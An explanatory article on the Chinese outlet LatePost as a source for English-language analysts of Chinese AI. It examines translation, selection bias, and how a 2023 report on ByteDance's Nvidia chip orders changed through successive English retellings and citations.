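# LatePost as a source for English-language analysts of Chinese AI

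## What is LatePost, and why do analysts abroad want to read it?

LatePost (晚点) is a Chinese business and technology news outlet. It publishes mainly on WeChat, the Tencent app that most people in China use for messages and news, and also has a podcast. Analysts abroad who follow Chinese AI companies value its exclusives about what happens inside those companies and its long interviews with their founders. Most of them read its reporting second-hand in English, in newsletters that translate Chinese technology writing or in short news items that credit LatePost.

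### What it publishes, and who runs it

An exclusive can be a small piece of news that a company had no reason to announce. On 27 December 2022 LatePost reported that Chen Xi, who ran ByteDance's news app Jinri Toutiao, was leaving to lead product and data science for the e-commerce department of TikTok, another ByteDance app. Zhang Chao, the head of a free-novels app, would take over Toutiao and try to connect ByteDance's Chinese apps more closely. TechNode, a site about Chinese technology, reported all this in English a day later in a three-sentence brief, *ByteDance sends Jinri Toutiao's head Chen Xi to TikTok* (2022).

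Two job changes became informative when TechNode reported them alongside TikTok's trouble in repeating its commercial success outside China. An analyst could then see where ByteDance was sending a senior product manager, and guess why. Job changes also matter to analysts who follow AI laboratories, because one team leader's move may be the first outward sign that the company has changed its plans. Exclusives of this kind usually rely on unnamed sources, so readers have to trust LatePost about how it got the information.

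In the interviews, by contrast, founders speak on the record under their own names, so an analyst can quote them and compare their words with what the company does a year later. But founders also choose what to leave out.

LatePost publishes short daily news under the name Zao Zhi Dao (晚点早知道). Huang Junjie, LatePost's chief editor and a partner in the business, told Telum Media, which tracks the media industry in Asia and the Pacific, that he thought many financial news stories were either too long or too boring (*Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*). Zao Zhi Dao therefore began with brief daily coverage of companies going public, and he planned to extend it to other sectors and to channels outside WeChat. LatePost launched its podcast, LateTalk, separately to cover the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption, according to Telum Media's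 *LatePost rolls out LateTalk*.

Huang also told Telum Media that *Caijing*, a Chinese business magazine, is a minority shareholder in LatePost. Little else about its ownership is easy to find in English. Huang did not name the other shareholders or the founder, and he did not say when LatePost was founded, but the TechNode brief shows that it was publishing exclusives by the end of 2022.

At the time of the interview, the newsroom had 14 reporters and editors. Huang was hiring, expected several experienced journalists within weeks, and planned to set up more desks for particular subjects. The interview is undated, and with so much hiring under way, the newsroom probably did not stay at 14 for long. Telum's directory of journalists, which it sells to public-relations firms, lists 30 contacts for LatePost, but that number counts people a press officer might write to, not the size of the staff.

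LatePost's hiring notices give some idea of what its newsroom is like. Huang had worked in the media for over a decade before he joined, including as chief writer at the magazine *CBN Weekly*, a founding member of the technology site ifanr and a co-founder of the news site Qdaily, according to Telum Media's *LatePost appoints new Chief Editor (Beijing)*. Telum Media's *Zhang Jiahao now with LatePost (Beijing)* records that Zhang, a reporter, came from the technology site Huxiu to cover hardware, consumer electronics and semiconductors. A reporter who covers chips every week can build up sources that a general business reporter would struggle to find, and those sources are useful for covering AI companies, which depend on chips.

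LatePost started by covering China's large internet companies. Huang says it widened its coverage because those companies had themselves spread into everything. He listed Tencent, Alibaba, the food-delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi and the property platform Beike, and called them the most dynamic parts of the economy, which also reflect "the contradictions in our society". Several of these companies now develop AI models. Meituan, for example, released a trillion-parameter model in 2026. LatePost's years of contacts in Big Tech therefore already gave it access to a good part of the AI industry.

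### Publishing inside WeChat

Publishers reach readers on WeChat through Official Accounts, which are channels inside the app. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, published by ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about China and technology, compares the system to Substack, an American newsletter service. Anyone can open an Official Account. Its articles go to subscribers' feeds, and subscribers pass them on to friends and groups. Government bodies, state and independent news media, companies and individual enthusiasts all publish this way, so a LatePost exclusive appears in the same feed as ministry notices and company publicity.

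Huang told Telum Media that WeChat limits how many times a day an account can publish and, without going into detail, that it is hard to make money there. The limit matters more for news than for essays. A newspaper can post a two-line item on its website at any hour and correct or extend it in a second item soon after, but a publisher with a daily limit has to decide whether a small story is worth one of its posts. That may be part of why Huang wanted Zao Zhi Dao on other channels as well.

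He was more forthcoming about page views. He said that news will never be as attractive as emotional and sometimes provocative writing, and that LatePost's editors judge a story's quality themselves rather than by page views. But he thought a page view on WeChat means more than one on a website or news aggregator, because most WeChat users reach an article through a link from a friend or group, and people share only what they find valuable or important.

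The two remarks are hard to reconcile. If emotional writing attracts more readers, some of them will surely share it, so a high read count could reflect provocation as easily as importance. Huang's argument is more useful for explaining how a serious article can find readers on WeChat. If people in the industry send it to one another, it does not need a place on a front page. The number of people who opened a particular LatePost story is very weak evidence that the story is right.

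WeChat also gives foreign readers less help than an ordinary website might. A button at the top of each article translates the full text, but ChinaTalk rates the translation as mediocre compared with ChatGPT's. Publishers often restrict comments, so an analyst who doubts a detail may find no insiders debating it below the article and have to look elsewhere on the Chinese internet, such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where AI engineers discuss their own work.

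### The gap it fills

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much money DeepSeek, a private company and the Chinese AI laboratory best known abroad, is raising. In October 2026 Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, gathered that week's conflicting reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). One figure was at least $12 billion, CNBC's sources said as much as $15 billion, and Chinese outlets reported around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). The round would be one of the largest private investments in any AI company, but outsiders had to rely on press reports for its size.

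Two of DeepSeek's rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, disclose more because they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must now publish accounts. But accounts come out months after the events and contain little about who runs which team or why a model was late. Analysts still depend on company insiders to tell reporters these things, and most of those reporters write in Chinese.

The other half of the gap is that few analysts abroad read Chinese. *ChinAI Newsletter*, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, is based on the premise that the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people who share it in Chinese. Peng's news index gives a rough idea of how much coverage is in Chinese. Of the 132 stories about Chinese AI that it tracked in the first full week of October 2026, 68 were in Chinese and 64 in English.

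The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers a quiet holiday week and depends on which outlets the index follows, and two stories in different languages may report the same event. It also doesn't measure how many of the 68 contained anything an English reader could not have found elsewhere. A better reason to read Chinese reporting is the kind of fact in the Chen Xi story, which came out first in Chinese and reached English readers a day later in three sentences.

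### LatePost among its neighbours

ChinaTalk writes that people often describe LatePost as "China's version of The Information", after the American subscription site known for scoops about technology companies. It praises LatePost's deep sourcing, exclusive interviews with founders and long articles that cut through hype, and calls the podcast a must-listen for anyone trying to understand Chinese AI. ChinaTalk is a newsletter that relies on WeChat for much of its own coverage, so it is an experienced reader of such outlets, but its recommendation is not a check of how often LatePost's exclusives turned out to be true. The comparison with The Information is a fair guide to the type of story LatePost publishes, but not to its ownership, income or freedom to publish.

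Other Chinese outlets serve different purposes. ChinaTalk rates 36Kr's original business reporting highly and likens the outlet to TechCrunch, the American start-up news site. But 36Kr also presents itself as a platform for start-ups, large technology companies, investors and local governments, with services ranging from investment to public relations. QbitAI is a media start-up that covers only AI, in an accessible style and with attention to popular trends. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* describes Leiphone as a portal for Chinese science and technology with a focus on AI.

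Other Chinese outlets also publish important AI stories. In that issue, from the summer of 2026, ChinAI previewed ten recent Chinese articles on AI from ten different sources, none of them LatePost. Leiphone's article covered Meituan's model, the first trillion-parameter model that a company had trained entirely on Chinese chips, using a cluster of 50,000. Ding also warned that some outlets had wrongly credited DeepSeek and Zhipu with training their latest models on Chinese chips alone. Both points matter to analysts who follow export controls, and those who read only LatePost that week would have missed them.

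## How does a LatePost article reach an English-language reader?

A LatePost article can reach an English-language reader as a full translation, as a news brief or through machine translation. Someone has to choose the article for a full translation or a brief, and translators often choose articles from other outlets. The best-known translated interview with a Chinese AI founder, the one with DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, first appeared in Waves, a sub-brand of 36Kr, rather than in LatePost.

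### How ChinAI chooses and translates

Ding is unusually open about how he chooses articles to translate. Every few months he publishes an issue called "Around the Horn", for which he scans his usual Chinese sources and previews ten articles from the past week or so that interested him. Each preview has a short summary, a note on who published the article, and a link to the Chinese original. Readers vote by replying to the email or leaving a comment, with extra weight for paying subscribers, and Ding translates the winner as the next week's feature.

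ChinAI's source notes help readers who have never heard of an outlet. The summer 2026 issue identifies one publisher, CAICT, as a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Ding also says he has followed another account, Shuzi Lichang, since 2021 but has not browsed it closely.

The vote is only a loose check on his taste, because he draws up the list. Two readers voted in the public comments below that issue. One ranked an article about education third and admitted bias, because they had taken a course from the professor whose lecture it covers.

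Ding picks the feature himself for most issues, without a vote. Of the twelve issues he published between 9 March and the start of June 2026, only two were "Around the Horn". Around the newsletter's third anniversary, he said on a McKinsey Global Institute podcast that he usually made a full translation of something he "really enjoyed reading that week".

A ChinAI issue typically contains a few key passages with Ding's comments and links to a Google Doc with the full translation. Ding's issue of 27 April 2026, on the release of DeepSeek's V4 model, linked to two such documents. Someone who cites a ChinAI issue may therefore have read only a few paragraphs of the translated article.

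An article on Ding's list can also reach English-language readers without winning the vote. On 27 August 2025 a venture-capital channel of TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, published a piece on the unglamorous side of AI start-ups, based on twelve face-to-face interviews with developers. Ding previewed it soon afterwards in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, highlighting that an AI agent with tens of thousands of users had fewer than ten paying subscribers. A volunteer then posted a translation on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a main subject, and included the Chinese title, date, authors and a link.

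Neither that list nor the summer 2026 one includes a LatePost article. Together they contain twenty articles from sixteen sources. LatePost's absence is weak evidence that Ding passes it over, because even if one in twenty of his picks came from LatePost, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding no LatePost articles among twenty picks.

### The DeepSeek interview

In July 2024, Waves published a long interview with Liang, who rarely speaks to the press. ChinaTalk's English version, *Deepseek*, adds a several-paragraph introduction to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that pays for it, and a list of the interview's main points. It also names the Chinese writer and editor and links to both the WeChat original and an archived copy, which readers can use if the original disappears.

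Some Chinese phrases appear beside the English, so readers who know Chinese can check how they were translated. Square brackets separate comments by the translator or by ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, from Liang's answers.

A translator's note can also mislead. Chinese business writers have long used "catfish" for a newcomer that stirs up complacent rivals. The interviewer uses the word in a question to Liang, who replies that DeepSeek became a catfish by accident. The translator suggests in a note that Liang is probably referring to a television series by Wong Kar-wai.

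Quotations from English speakers carry a different risk, because they are translated into Chinese and then back into English. Waves quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, in Chinese. ChinaTalk's translation renders his description of DeepSeek's staff as "unfathomable geniuses" in one place and "inscrutable wizards" in another, both times in quotation marks. At most one of these can be what Clark wrote. An analyst who wants to quote an English speaker from a Chinese article has to look for the original English.

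The introduction also matters, because it is often the part readers remember. ChinaTalk's includes chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek has more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which would be far more computing power than the 10,000 older chips it publicly acknowledged. MR Online, a left-wing American site, wrote an introduction to its own translation of the interview after DeepSeek's R1 model had become famous in January 2025. Its editors said China had built one of the world's best AI models with just $6 million.

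Neither figure comes from Liang. In the interview, he says that bans on shipping advanced chips to China were the problem and that money never was. Readers who have just seen Patel's guess may doubt Liang's complaint about the bans, while those who have just seen the $6 million figure may conclude that the bans had failed. That is a large difference for anyone working on export controls, and it comes entirely from what two sets of editors placed before the same interview.

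ChinaTalk has also translated TMTPost's 2024 interview with Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree. *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, ChinaTalk's translation of an interview with Yang Zhilin, comes from Overseas Unicorn, another Official Account. None of these three translations comes from LatePost, although ChinaTalk warmly recommends LatePost's founder interviews.

### Two translations of one Yang interview

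Yang founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot. Several of his interviews are available in English, including four from other outlets that readers could easily mistake for LatePost's work, because LatePost is known partly for interviews of this kind. A volunteer also translated the Overseas Unicorn interview of 21 February 2024 in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, on LessWrong, together with one that Zhang Xiaojun wrote for Tencent News and one from the technology site Aifaner. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* condenses the fourth, from the podcast First Push.

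ChinaTalk and the volunteer both translated the Overseas Unicorn interview, so an English reader can compare the two versions. The technical numbers match. In both, Yang is confident that Moonshot can train a model with 10^26 computing operations within a year.

The two versions attribute another number differently. In ChinaTalk's, the interviewers say "we estimate" that OpenAI has at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The volunteer wrote "It's estimated", so a reader of that version cannot tell that the estimate is the interviewers' own. This is probably the most important difference between the two texts for an analyst who wants to use the number.

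Yang's opinions also differ slightly between the two translations. In ChinaTalk's version, he sees merit in "the Asian mindset towards commercialization", which the volunteer translates as "Oriental utilitarianism". LessWrong readers could easily misunderstand the volunteer's phrase, because utilitarianism usually means a theory of ethics there. ChinaTalk also writes "interpretability" where the volunteer writes "explainability". The Chinese term covers both, but many AI researchers use "interpretability" specifically for the study of what happens inside a model.

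The volunteer's version has one great advantage, a glossary with the Chinese terms. In the Tencent interview, Zhang asks what Yang would like to say to others in the industry, and Yang appears to answer with the Japanese word "Ganbatte". The glossary shows that the translator used this word for a Chinese phrase meaning "let's work hard together". Notes also explain background that a Chinese reader would know, such as the arbitration case Yang's earlier investors had brought against him in Hong Kong.

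Company names are harder to repair. The volunteer's English translation of the Tencent interview lists "Lishi Capital" among Moonshot's investors. This is probably Monolith Management, whose Chinese name sounds much the same. Cao Xi, a co-founder of Monolith, spoke with Yang in the First Push conversation. A reader of both English texts would be unlikely to notice that Yang was probably talking to one of his own investors.

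Volunteer translators have no editor, so their care varies, but some check more than a newsletter on a deadline might. For example, the writer Gwern Branwen's website has an English translation of Liang's first interview with Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023). High-Flyer had announced its move into large models with a line it credited to the film director François Truffaut. The translator looked for the line and added a note that they could not confirm the quotation.

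### Briefs and retellings

English texts that carry LatePost's reporting tend to be short. In a typical news brief, such as TechNode's item about Chen Xi's move to TikTok, an editor chooses the story for its news value that day, keeps the main claim, credits LatePost and adds a line or two of context. Pandaily, another English-language site about Chinese technology, publishes similar items, and 36Kr's English pages also retell LatePost stories. An AI agent drafts most of Peng's weekly digest, Recode China AI, and Peng checks it.

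A brief is quick and usually credits its source, but it has little room for how the reporter learned something or how the company responded. An analyst who needs either will have to read the Chinese original.

Longer retellings can be harder to use than a brief. In January 2025, rumours spread that 01.AI, the start-up of investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, was short of money, was selling itself to Alibaba and would give up pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. A day after the news broke, Lee explained the changes to LatePost. Longport, an online brokerage, published an account of his remarks on an English-language page.

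The page uses the name "Zero One Infinity" for the company, a loose rendering of its Chinese name that suggests machine translation. An analyst who searched for "01.AI" could miss the page. According to the page's summary, the company will stop pursuing very large models and train faster, cheaper ones. Further down, Lee is quoted as saying, "We will continue to do pre-training." The two statements are compatible, but an analyst who read only the summary might count 01.AI among the companies that had stopped building their own models, which is the rumour Lee was denying.

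### What machine translation changes

Professional translators were already worried about their future in March 2024, when Ding translated an op-ed by one of them from the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, the translator gives an example from an online argument about whether bilingual children learn to speak later. A paper's abstract reported "limited evidence" that they do, which in academic English means the evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated the phrase into Chinese as if there were some evidence, within limits.

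She was translating from English into Chinese with early 2024 systems. Models have improved a lot since then, and a good one would probably get that sentence right now. But the wrong Chinese was also smooth, so nothing in it would have made a reader suspicious. Readers can no longer rely on clumsy wording as a sign that they should be careful with a machine translation.

Chinese headlines often mark an unconfirmed claim with the character 或, which can mean "may" or "or". If a translation drops it, a rumour about a company's plans reads as an announcement. Analysts using a machine-translated exclusive should above all check whether the Chinese is as certain as the English.

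The op-ed compares machine translation to McDonald's because it is convenient, cheap and good enough for people in a hurry. It predicts that the best human translators will survive, like Michelin-starred chefs. Ding places his own work between the two, comparing it to soup noodles from a small shop that locals love.

Chinese publishers have since begun to publish AI translations of their own articles. Caixin Global's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers* (2025) is an AI translation of a cover story on six Chinese AI start-ups from the business magazine *Caixin Weekly*. Caixin labels the translation, warns that the English may contain inaccuracies and adds a 30-second summary. The label is useful because Longport's readers have to guess from an odd company name that they are reading a machine translation. But it doesn't show which sentences are wrong, so a careful reader still needs the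 Chinese original for anything important.

Some writers on Chinese AI instead edit their source material heavily. In a note to *Topology of "China AI"*, a newsletter piece based on conversations with people in the industry, the writer explains that AI transcription was not enough and that the piece took hours of editing, restructuring and research. The result is presumably easier to follow than a raw transcript, but analysts should be more cautious about quoting sentences from a rearranged conversation as someone's exact words.

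English-language readers can now translate any LatePost article with a current model, or even with WeChat's weaker translation button, instead of waiting for Ding or ChinaTalk. They still have to learn that the article exists, usually from someone who reads Chinese.

### What readers do not see

Translators choose articles that interest them and their subscribers, so the translations are not a representative sample of LatePost's output. A newsletter about AI has little reason to translate articles about food delivery or property platforms, which LatePost's chief editor told Telum Media it also covers. An analyst who reads LatePost only in English will therefore tend to think it focuses more on AI than it does.

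Selection can also distort how accurate LatePost appears. Surprising exclusives are more likely to appear in English than ones that confirm what everybody expected, and surprising claims are generally more often wrong. On the other hand, a translator who waits a few months can leave out stories that have already proved false. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but either way, the share of translated stories that turned out to be true would be a poor estimate of LatePost's overall accuracy.

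Translators also choose which parts of an article to keep. 36Kr published a heavily abridged Chinese version of Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk essay about AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Qian writes in ChinaTalk's guide that the translator removed the comparison of American and Chinese regulation, the section linking Chinese policy to low birth rates, and the discussion of a Chinese app as a possible security threat to the United States. The translator also changed "the Great Firewall" to "the Great Wall". Qian guessed that some of the cuts were political and the others were made for length.

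Qian could list the cuts because Qian wrote the essay. An English reader of a condensed LatePost interview has no such list, and the missing part may be the one that matters for policy. The easiest check is to machine-translate the linked original and see whether it is much longer than the published translation.

Timing affects interviews most of all. ChinaTalk translated the Waves interview when DeepSeek's models were already attracting attention abroad, and many more people read it after R1, when Liang's confidence looked like foresight. In the Tencent interview, Yang puts the chance that scaling up models will ultimately fail at "about 0". English readers know this because his company, Moonshot, did well enough for a volunteer to take an interest in what he had said. An equally confident interview from early 2024 is unlikely to have been translated if the founder ran out of money by the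 autumn.

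## How do analysts cite LatePost, and what happens to a claim on the way?

Analysts sometimes use LatePost's reporting but cite only the English article where they found it. This happened with a June 2023 exclusive about ByteDance's orders for Nvidia chips. An American think tank used one of its figures in an estimate of chip smuggling, and several news sites changed the story as they retold it.

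### A LatePost figure in a smuggling estimate

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Grunewald and Fist's working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Their median estimate was that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

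The simulation has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy chips in small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers use cloud-computing companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts to order chips in bulk, then send a share on to China. Grunewald and Fist had to guess how many chips one front could order in a year. They assumed it would want to stay out of the news, and set the limit at 100,000 because reports from 2023 suggested that ByteDance and Alibaba had placed orders of about that size.

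Their note for this sentence lists two articles. One is a Reuters story about a fine on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei, which has nothing to do with AI chip orders and is probably there by mistake. The other is Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA*, which credits LatePost in its first sentence. The note does not mention LatePost, so a reader has to open the link to learn that the figure came from a Chinese exclusive and that the note contains no other evidence for it.

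The figure had also changed slightly. Pandaily's headline names both companies, but its article attributes the 100,000 chips to ByteDance alone and gives no figure for Alibaba's 2023 orders. The mistake matters little because the simulation's limit applies to a single company, so ByteDance's order is the right comparison.

Pandaily's omission of a second order matters more. LatePost also reported that another company with a cloud business had ordered at least 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) worth of chips, or about 14,000 chips at $10,000 each. The press had therefore learned of an order a seventh the size of ByteDance's, which casts doubt on the idea that a front company could order almost 100,000 chips unnoticed. But the published accounts do not name the second buyer, and Chinese reporters have more reason to watch a large Chinese company than a mid-sized cloud provider in Vietnam.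 The limit may still be reasonable, but an analyst relying on Pandaily's article could not have taken the second order into account.

The limit on cloud orders probably has little effect on the median, because Grunewald and Fist give a 75 per cent chance that smugglers used only the shell companies and a 20 per cent chance that they used both routes. The limit matters much more at the top of the range, because ten fronts that each ordered 100,000 chips and diverted nearly all of them would add almost a million.

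In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS estimate to work out China's total supply of computing power. It arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, of which the 140,000 smuggled in 2024 make up 5 per cent. For its upper limit on smuggling, ChinaTalk added 780,000 chips, the top of the CNAS range, to its own upper figure for 2025. LatePost's report affects that number only slightly, but ChinaTalk's readers have no way of seeing that it does.

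In another note, Grunewald and Fist cite a Chinese article on the black market in chips directly, giving its author, title and outlet in both languages. They could have cited LatePost in the same way, naming Pandaily as the English text they had read.

### One report and its retellings

The earliest English version was probably a TechNode brief of 14 June 2023, which linked to LatePost's article. TechNode reported that ByteDance had placed orders with Nvidia that year for more than $1 billion worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI models. The brief also covered the second company's order and compared ByteDance's purchase with Nvidia's sales of commercial GPUs in China the year before.

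Pandaily's article appeared the same day and includes much more of the original. It attributes the figure of 100,000 chips to one source close to Nvidia and says they were A100s, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, and H800s, a version of the H100 made for China to comply with American export rules. It also has details useful to anyone studying how Chinese companies came to AI. A ByteDance insider recalled that the company had trained a language model with several billion parameters in 2020 and seen no commercial potential in it. Someone at Alibaba Cloud said Alibaba had bought at least tens of thousands of GPUs in 2018 and 2019, and that only about a tenth of them went to its AI research academy.

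Five days later JW Insights, a Chinese news service for the chip industry, published its own English item, Yuan's *Chinese tech giant ByteDance places over $1 billion GPU orders with NVIDIA*, which credited both LatePost and Pandaily. The next version, Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023), credits a Chinese publication called "Jitwei" and does not mention LatePost. "Jitwei" is probably a misspelling of Jiwei, the Chinese name of JW Insights. TechPowerUp's *Chinese Tech Firms Buying Plenty of NVIDIA Enterprise GPUs* (2023) uses the same spelling. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2023) led its 26 June issue with the story, under the Tom's Hardware headline.

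In August, TMTPost cited LatePost's report again in an article about a newer report from the *Financial Times*. *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023) named both outlets and kept their claims separate.

| English text | Credits | ByteDance's orders, compared with Nvidia's 2022 sales in China | The 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | LatePost | "approaching the total number of commercial GPUs" | No mention |
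| Pandaily | LatePost | "might approach the total number of commercial GPUs" | "received", counting pending orders |
| Yuan | LatePost, Pandaily | "approaching the total sales of commercial GPUs" | "received", counting pending orders |
| Tom's Hardware | "Jitwei" | "already caught up (in pure dollar terms)", later "eclipsed" | Ordered; unclear whether delivered |
| TechPowerUp | "Jitwei" | enough "to match" the whole Chinese tech market | Shipments "have been sent" |
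| Last Week in AI | Tom's Hardware's headline | "equivalent to what the entire Chinese market ordered" | Part of the order |
| Li | LatePost | "could equal" all commercial GPU orders | No mention |

TechNode and Pandaily both took the story from LatePost and used the verb "approach". The Chinese original therefore very likely did not say that ByteDance had matched the 2022 total. It probably also contained a word for "may", because Pandaily has "might" and Li has "could", and hurried translators are more likely to drop a hedge than to invent one. By the time the story reached Tom's Hardware, it had lost both the hedge and the gap between the two totals.

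The quantity being compared also changed. TechNode and Pandaily compare numbers of GPUs. Yuan wrote "total sales", which could mean chips or money, and Tom's Hardware took it to mean money. The two measures can differ a lot, because one of Nvidia's cheaper data-centre cards counts the same as an A100 in number of chips but much less in dollars.

Tom's Hardware also dropped the word "commercial" when it wrote that ByteDance had eclipsed Nvidia's sales in China for a whole year. Nvidia sells many other chips there, including chips for video games. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Nvidia's disclosed sales to China came to more than $9 billion in the year to October 2023. Those sales would have had to grow about ninefold in a year for ByteDance's $1 billion to exceed the previous year's total.

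LatePost's more modest comparison is plausible. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China bought nearly 198,000 A100s over roughly two years, before the United States banned their sale in October 2022. At $10,000 each, that is about $1 billion a year. This check is crude because it leaves out other data-centre chips and assumes the purchases were spread evenly over the period. ChinaTalk also has little confidence in the A100 figure.

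Pandaily's own wording is contradictory. It wrote that ByteDance had "so far received" 100,000 chips, "including both delivered and pending orders", but pending orders have not been received. LatePost's source was most likely giving one total for chips that had arrived and chips that had not. Yuan copied Pandaily's wording almost exactly. TechPowerUp then reported that the chips were on their way to ByteDance's data centres in mainland China.

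Tom's Hardware was more careful on this point. It noted that Nvidia had begun making the H800 only in March, so few could have arrived by June. It added that it was unclear whether the $1 billion was for delivered chips or only for orders. This is the main question for an analyst of export controls, because chips on order can't yet be used to train models, and a new rule can still block their delivery.

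### Do $1 billion and 100,000 chips fit together?

Dividing $1 billion by 100,000 chips gives $10,000 each. Tom's Hardware did this sum and presented the result as Nvidia's average selling price.

The price is believable for an A100. Pandaily gives Nvidia's list prices as $10,000 for an A100 and $36,000 for an H100, and says the Chinese versions were slightly cheaper. Large buyers such as ByteDance negotiated discounts directly with Nvidia, though scarcity pushed prices up.

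But $10,000 is far too low for an H800, and LatePost's source said that the 100,000 chips included H800s. If an H800 cost $30,000 and the other chips cost $10,000 each, an order with one H800 in ten would cost $1.2 billion, which fits "over $1 billion". If half the chips were H800s, the order would cost $2 billion, and LatePost would surely have reported that instead. So either ByteDance had ordered few H800s or the two figures do not cover the same chips.

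The second explanation is quite likely. The $1 billion was for orders placed in 2023, when Nvidia could no longer legally sell A100s to China. Any A100s among the 100,000 chips must have come from earlier orders, unless the source was using "A100" loosely for the A800, the version made for China. If some of the chips did come from earlier orders, ByteDance bought fewer than 100,000 with its $1 billion, so it paid more per chip than the $10,000 you get by dividing $1 billion by 100,000.

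### What the Financial Times added

On 9 August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had together ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) carries the Reuters account. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for GPUs due in 2024.

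LatePost and the *Financial Times* both reported figures of $1 billion and 100,000 chips, but for different things. LatePost's figures were for one company's orders of A100s and H800s. The *Financial Times* figures were for four companies and covered only the A800s due to arrive that year. An analyst skimming the two reports could easily take the *Financial Times* report as confirmation of LatePost's.

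The two reports can still both be right. Li also cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance had ordered 70,000 A800s for $700 million, for delivery in 2024. If ByteDance was also getting 30,000 of the A800s due in 2023, its orders came to 100,000 chips and $1 billion, which matches LatePost's figures. The 30,000 is a guess, but it is not far from an equal share of the 2023 chips among four companies. The chip models would not match, though a source might well have mixed up Nvidia's similar product names.

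This only makes sense if LatePost was counting orders rather than deliveries. If ByteDance had received 100,000 chips by June, it would be strange for four companies together to expect only that many A800s in all of 2023. Epoch AI's later estimates, cited by ChinaTalk, make such a delivery even less likely. Epoch AI estimated that China bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the year in which Nvidia could legally sell them there, so ByteDance would have needed to receive a very large part of the country's supply within a few months.

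Both A800 orders in the *Financial Times* report work out at $10,000 a chip. A dealer told the Chinese newspaper *The Paper* in early July that even bulk buyers were paying more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an A800, and by the end of the month Tencent's news site reported prices of at least 250,000 yuan for A800s and H800s. ByteDance was apparently getting its chips from Nvidia for much less than smaller companies paid dealers.

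An analyst cannot determine from either report how many chips ByteDance eventually got. The United States banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries were due, so Nvidia may never have shipped many of the chips in the $4 billion order. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, and the four buyers did not immediately respond.

The two reports may also not be independent of each other. LatePost's figure of 100,000 chips came from someone close to Nvidia, and Li describes the *Financial Times*'s sources as people close to Nvidia too. The same person may have spoken to both outlets, but readers cannot check because the sources are unnamed.

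### Counting the sources

A search for ByteDance's Nvidia orders could turn up reports from TechNode, Pandaily, JW Insights, Tom's Hardware, TechPowerUp and Last Week in AI, all from the same two weeks. All six depend on LatePost, so their agreement is evidence that LatePost published the story but doesn't make it more likely that ByteDance placed the orders. The figure of 100,000 chips has even less support, because it comes from one person who spoke to LatePost.

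Credits are the easiest way to trace a claim, but they fail when a site names only its immediate source. An analyst who relied on the credit in Tom's Hardware would count "Jitwei" as a second Chinese outlet with its own sources. Shared mistakes are often a better clue. Two reporters working separately would probably not both write that ByteDance had "received" pending orders, and two sites are unlikely to have misspelled Jiwei the same way by chance.

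Yuan copied several sentences from Pandaily but also included the second company's order of 1 billion yuan, which Pandaily left out, so Yuan must have seen LatePost's article or another account of it. This makes Yuan's item slightly more useful for reconstructing what LatePost wrote, but it is still not evidence of what ByteDance bought.

The *Financial Times* counts as a second report of the claim that large Chinese companies were placing very large orders with Nvidia in 2023, so an analyst can cite both it and LatePost. LatePost is the only source for ByteDance's total of 100,000 chips, and a citation for that figure should name LatePost and then the English text the analyst read.

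A search for confirmation in Chinese, though sensible, can lead back to the same source. The American financial site Benzinga rewrote Pandaily's article in English and Spanish, and in the Spanish version "might approach" became "podrían alcanzar" ("could reach"). The online brokerage Futu reposted the English version in *Nvidia's Win in China*, with a Chinese translation under each paragraph. The Chinese text states that ByteDance already has 100,000 chips and credits the news to 潘德日報, a literal rendering of "Pandaily" that reads like the name of a Chinese newspaper.

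## How far can LatePost be relied on?

LatePost's August 2026 report on ByteDance's next AI model has held up fairly well so far, although ByteDance has not confirmed the model's size. That is only one report, and nobody appears to have counted how many LatePost exclusives turned out to be wrong. Analysts therefore also have to consider how Chinese rules on online news, the need for income and access, and the use of unnamed sources could distort its reporting.

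### Who may publish news on WeChat

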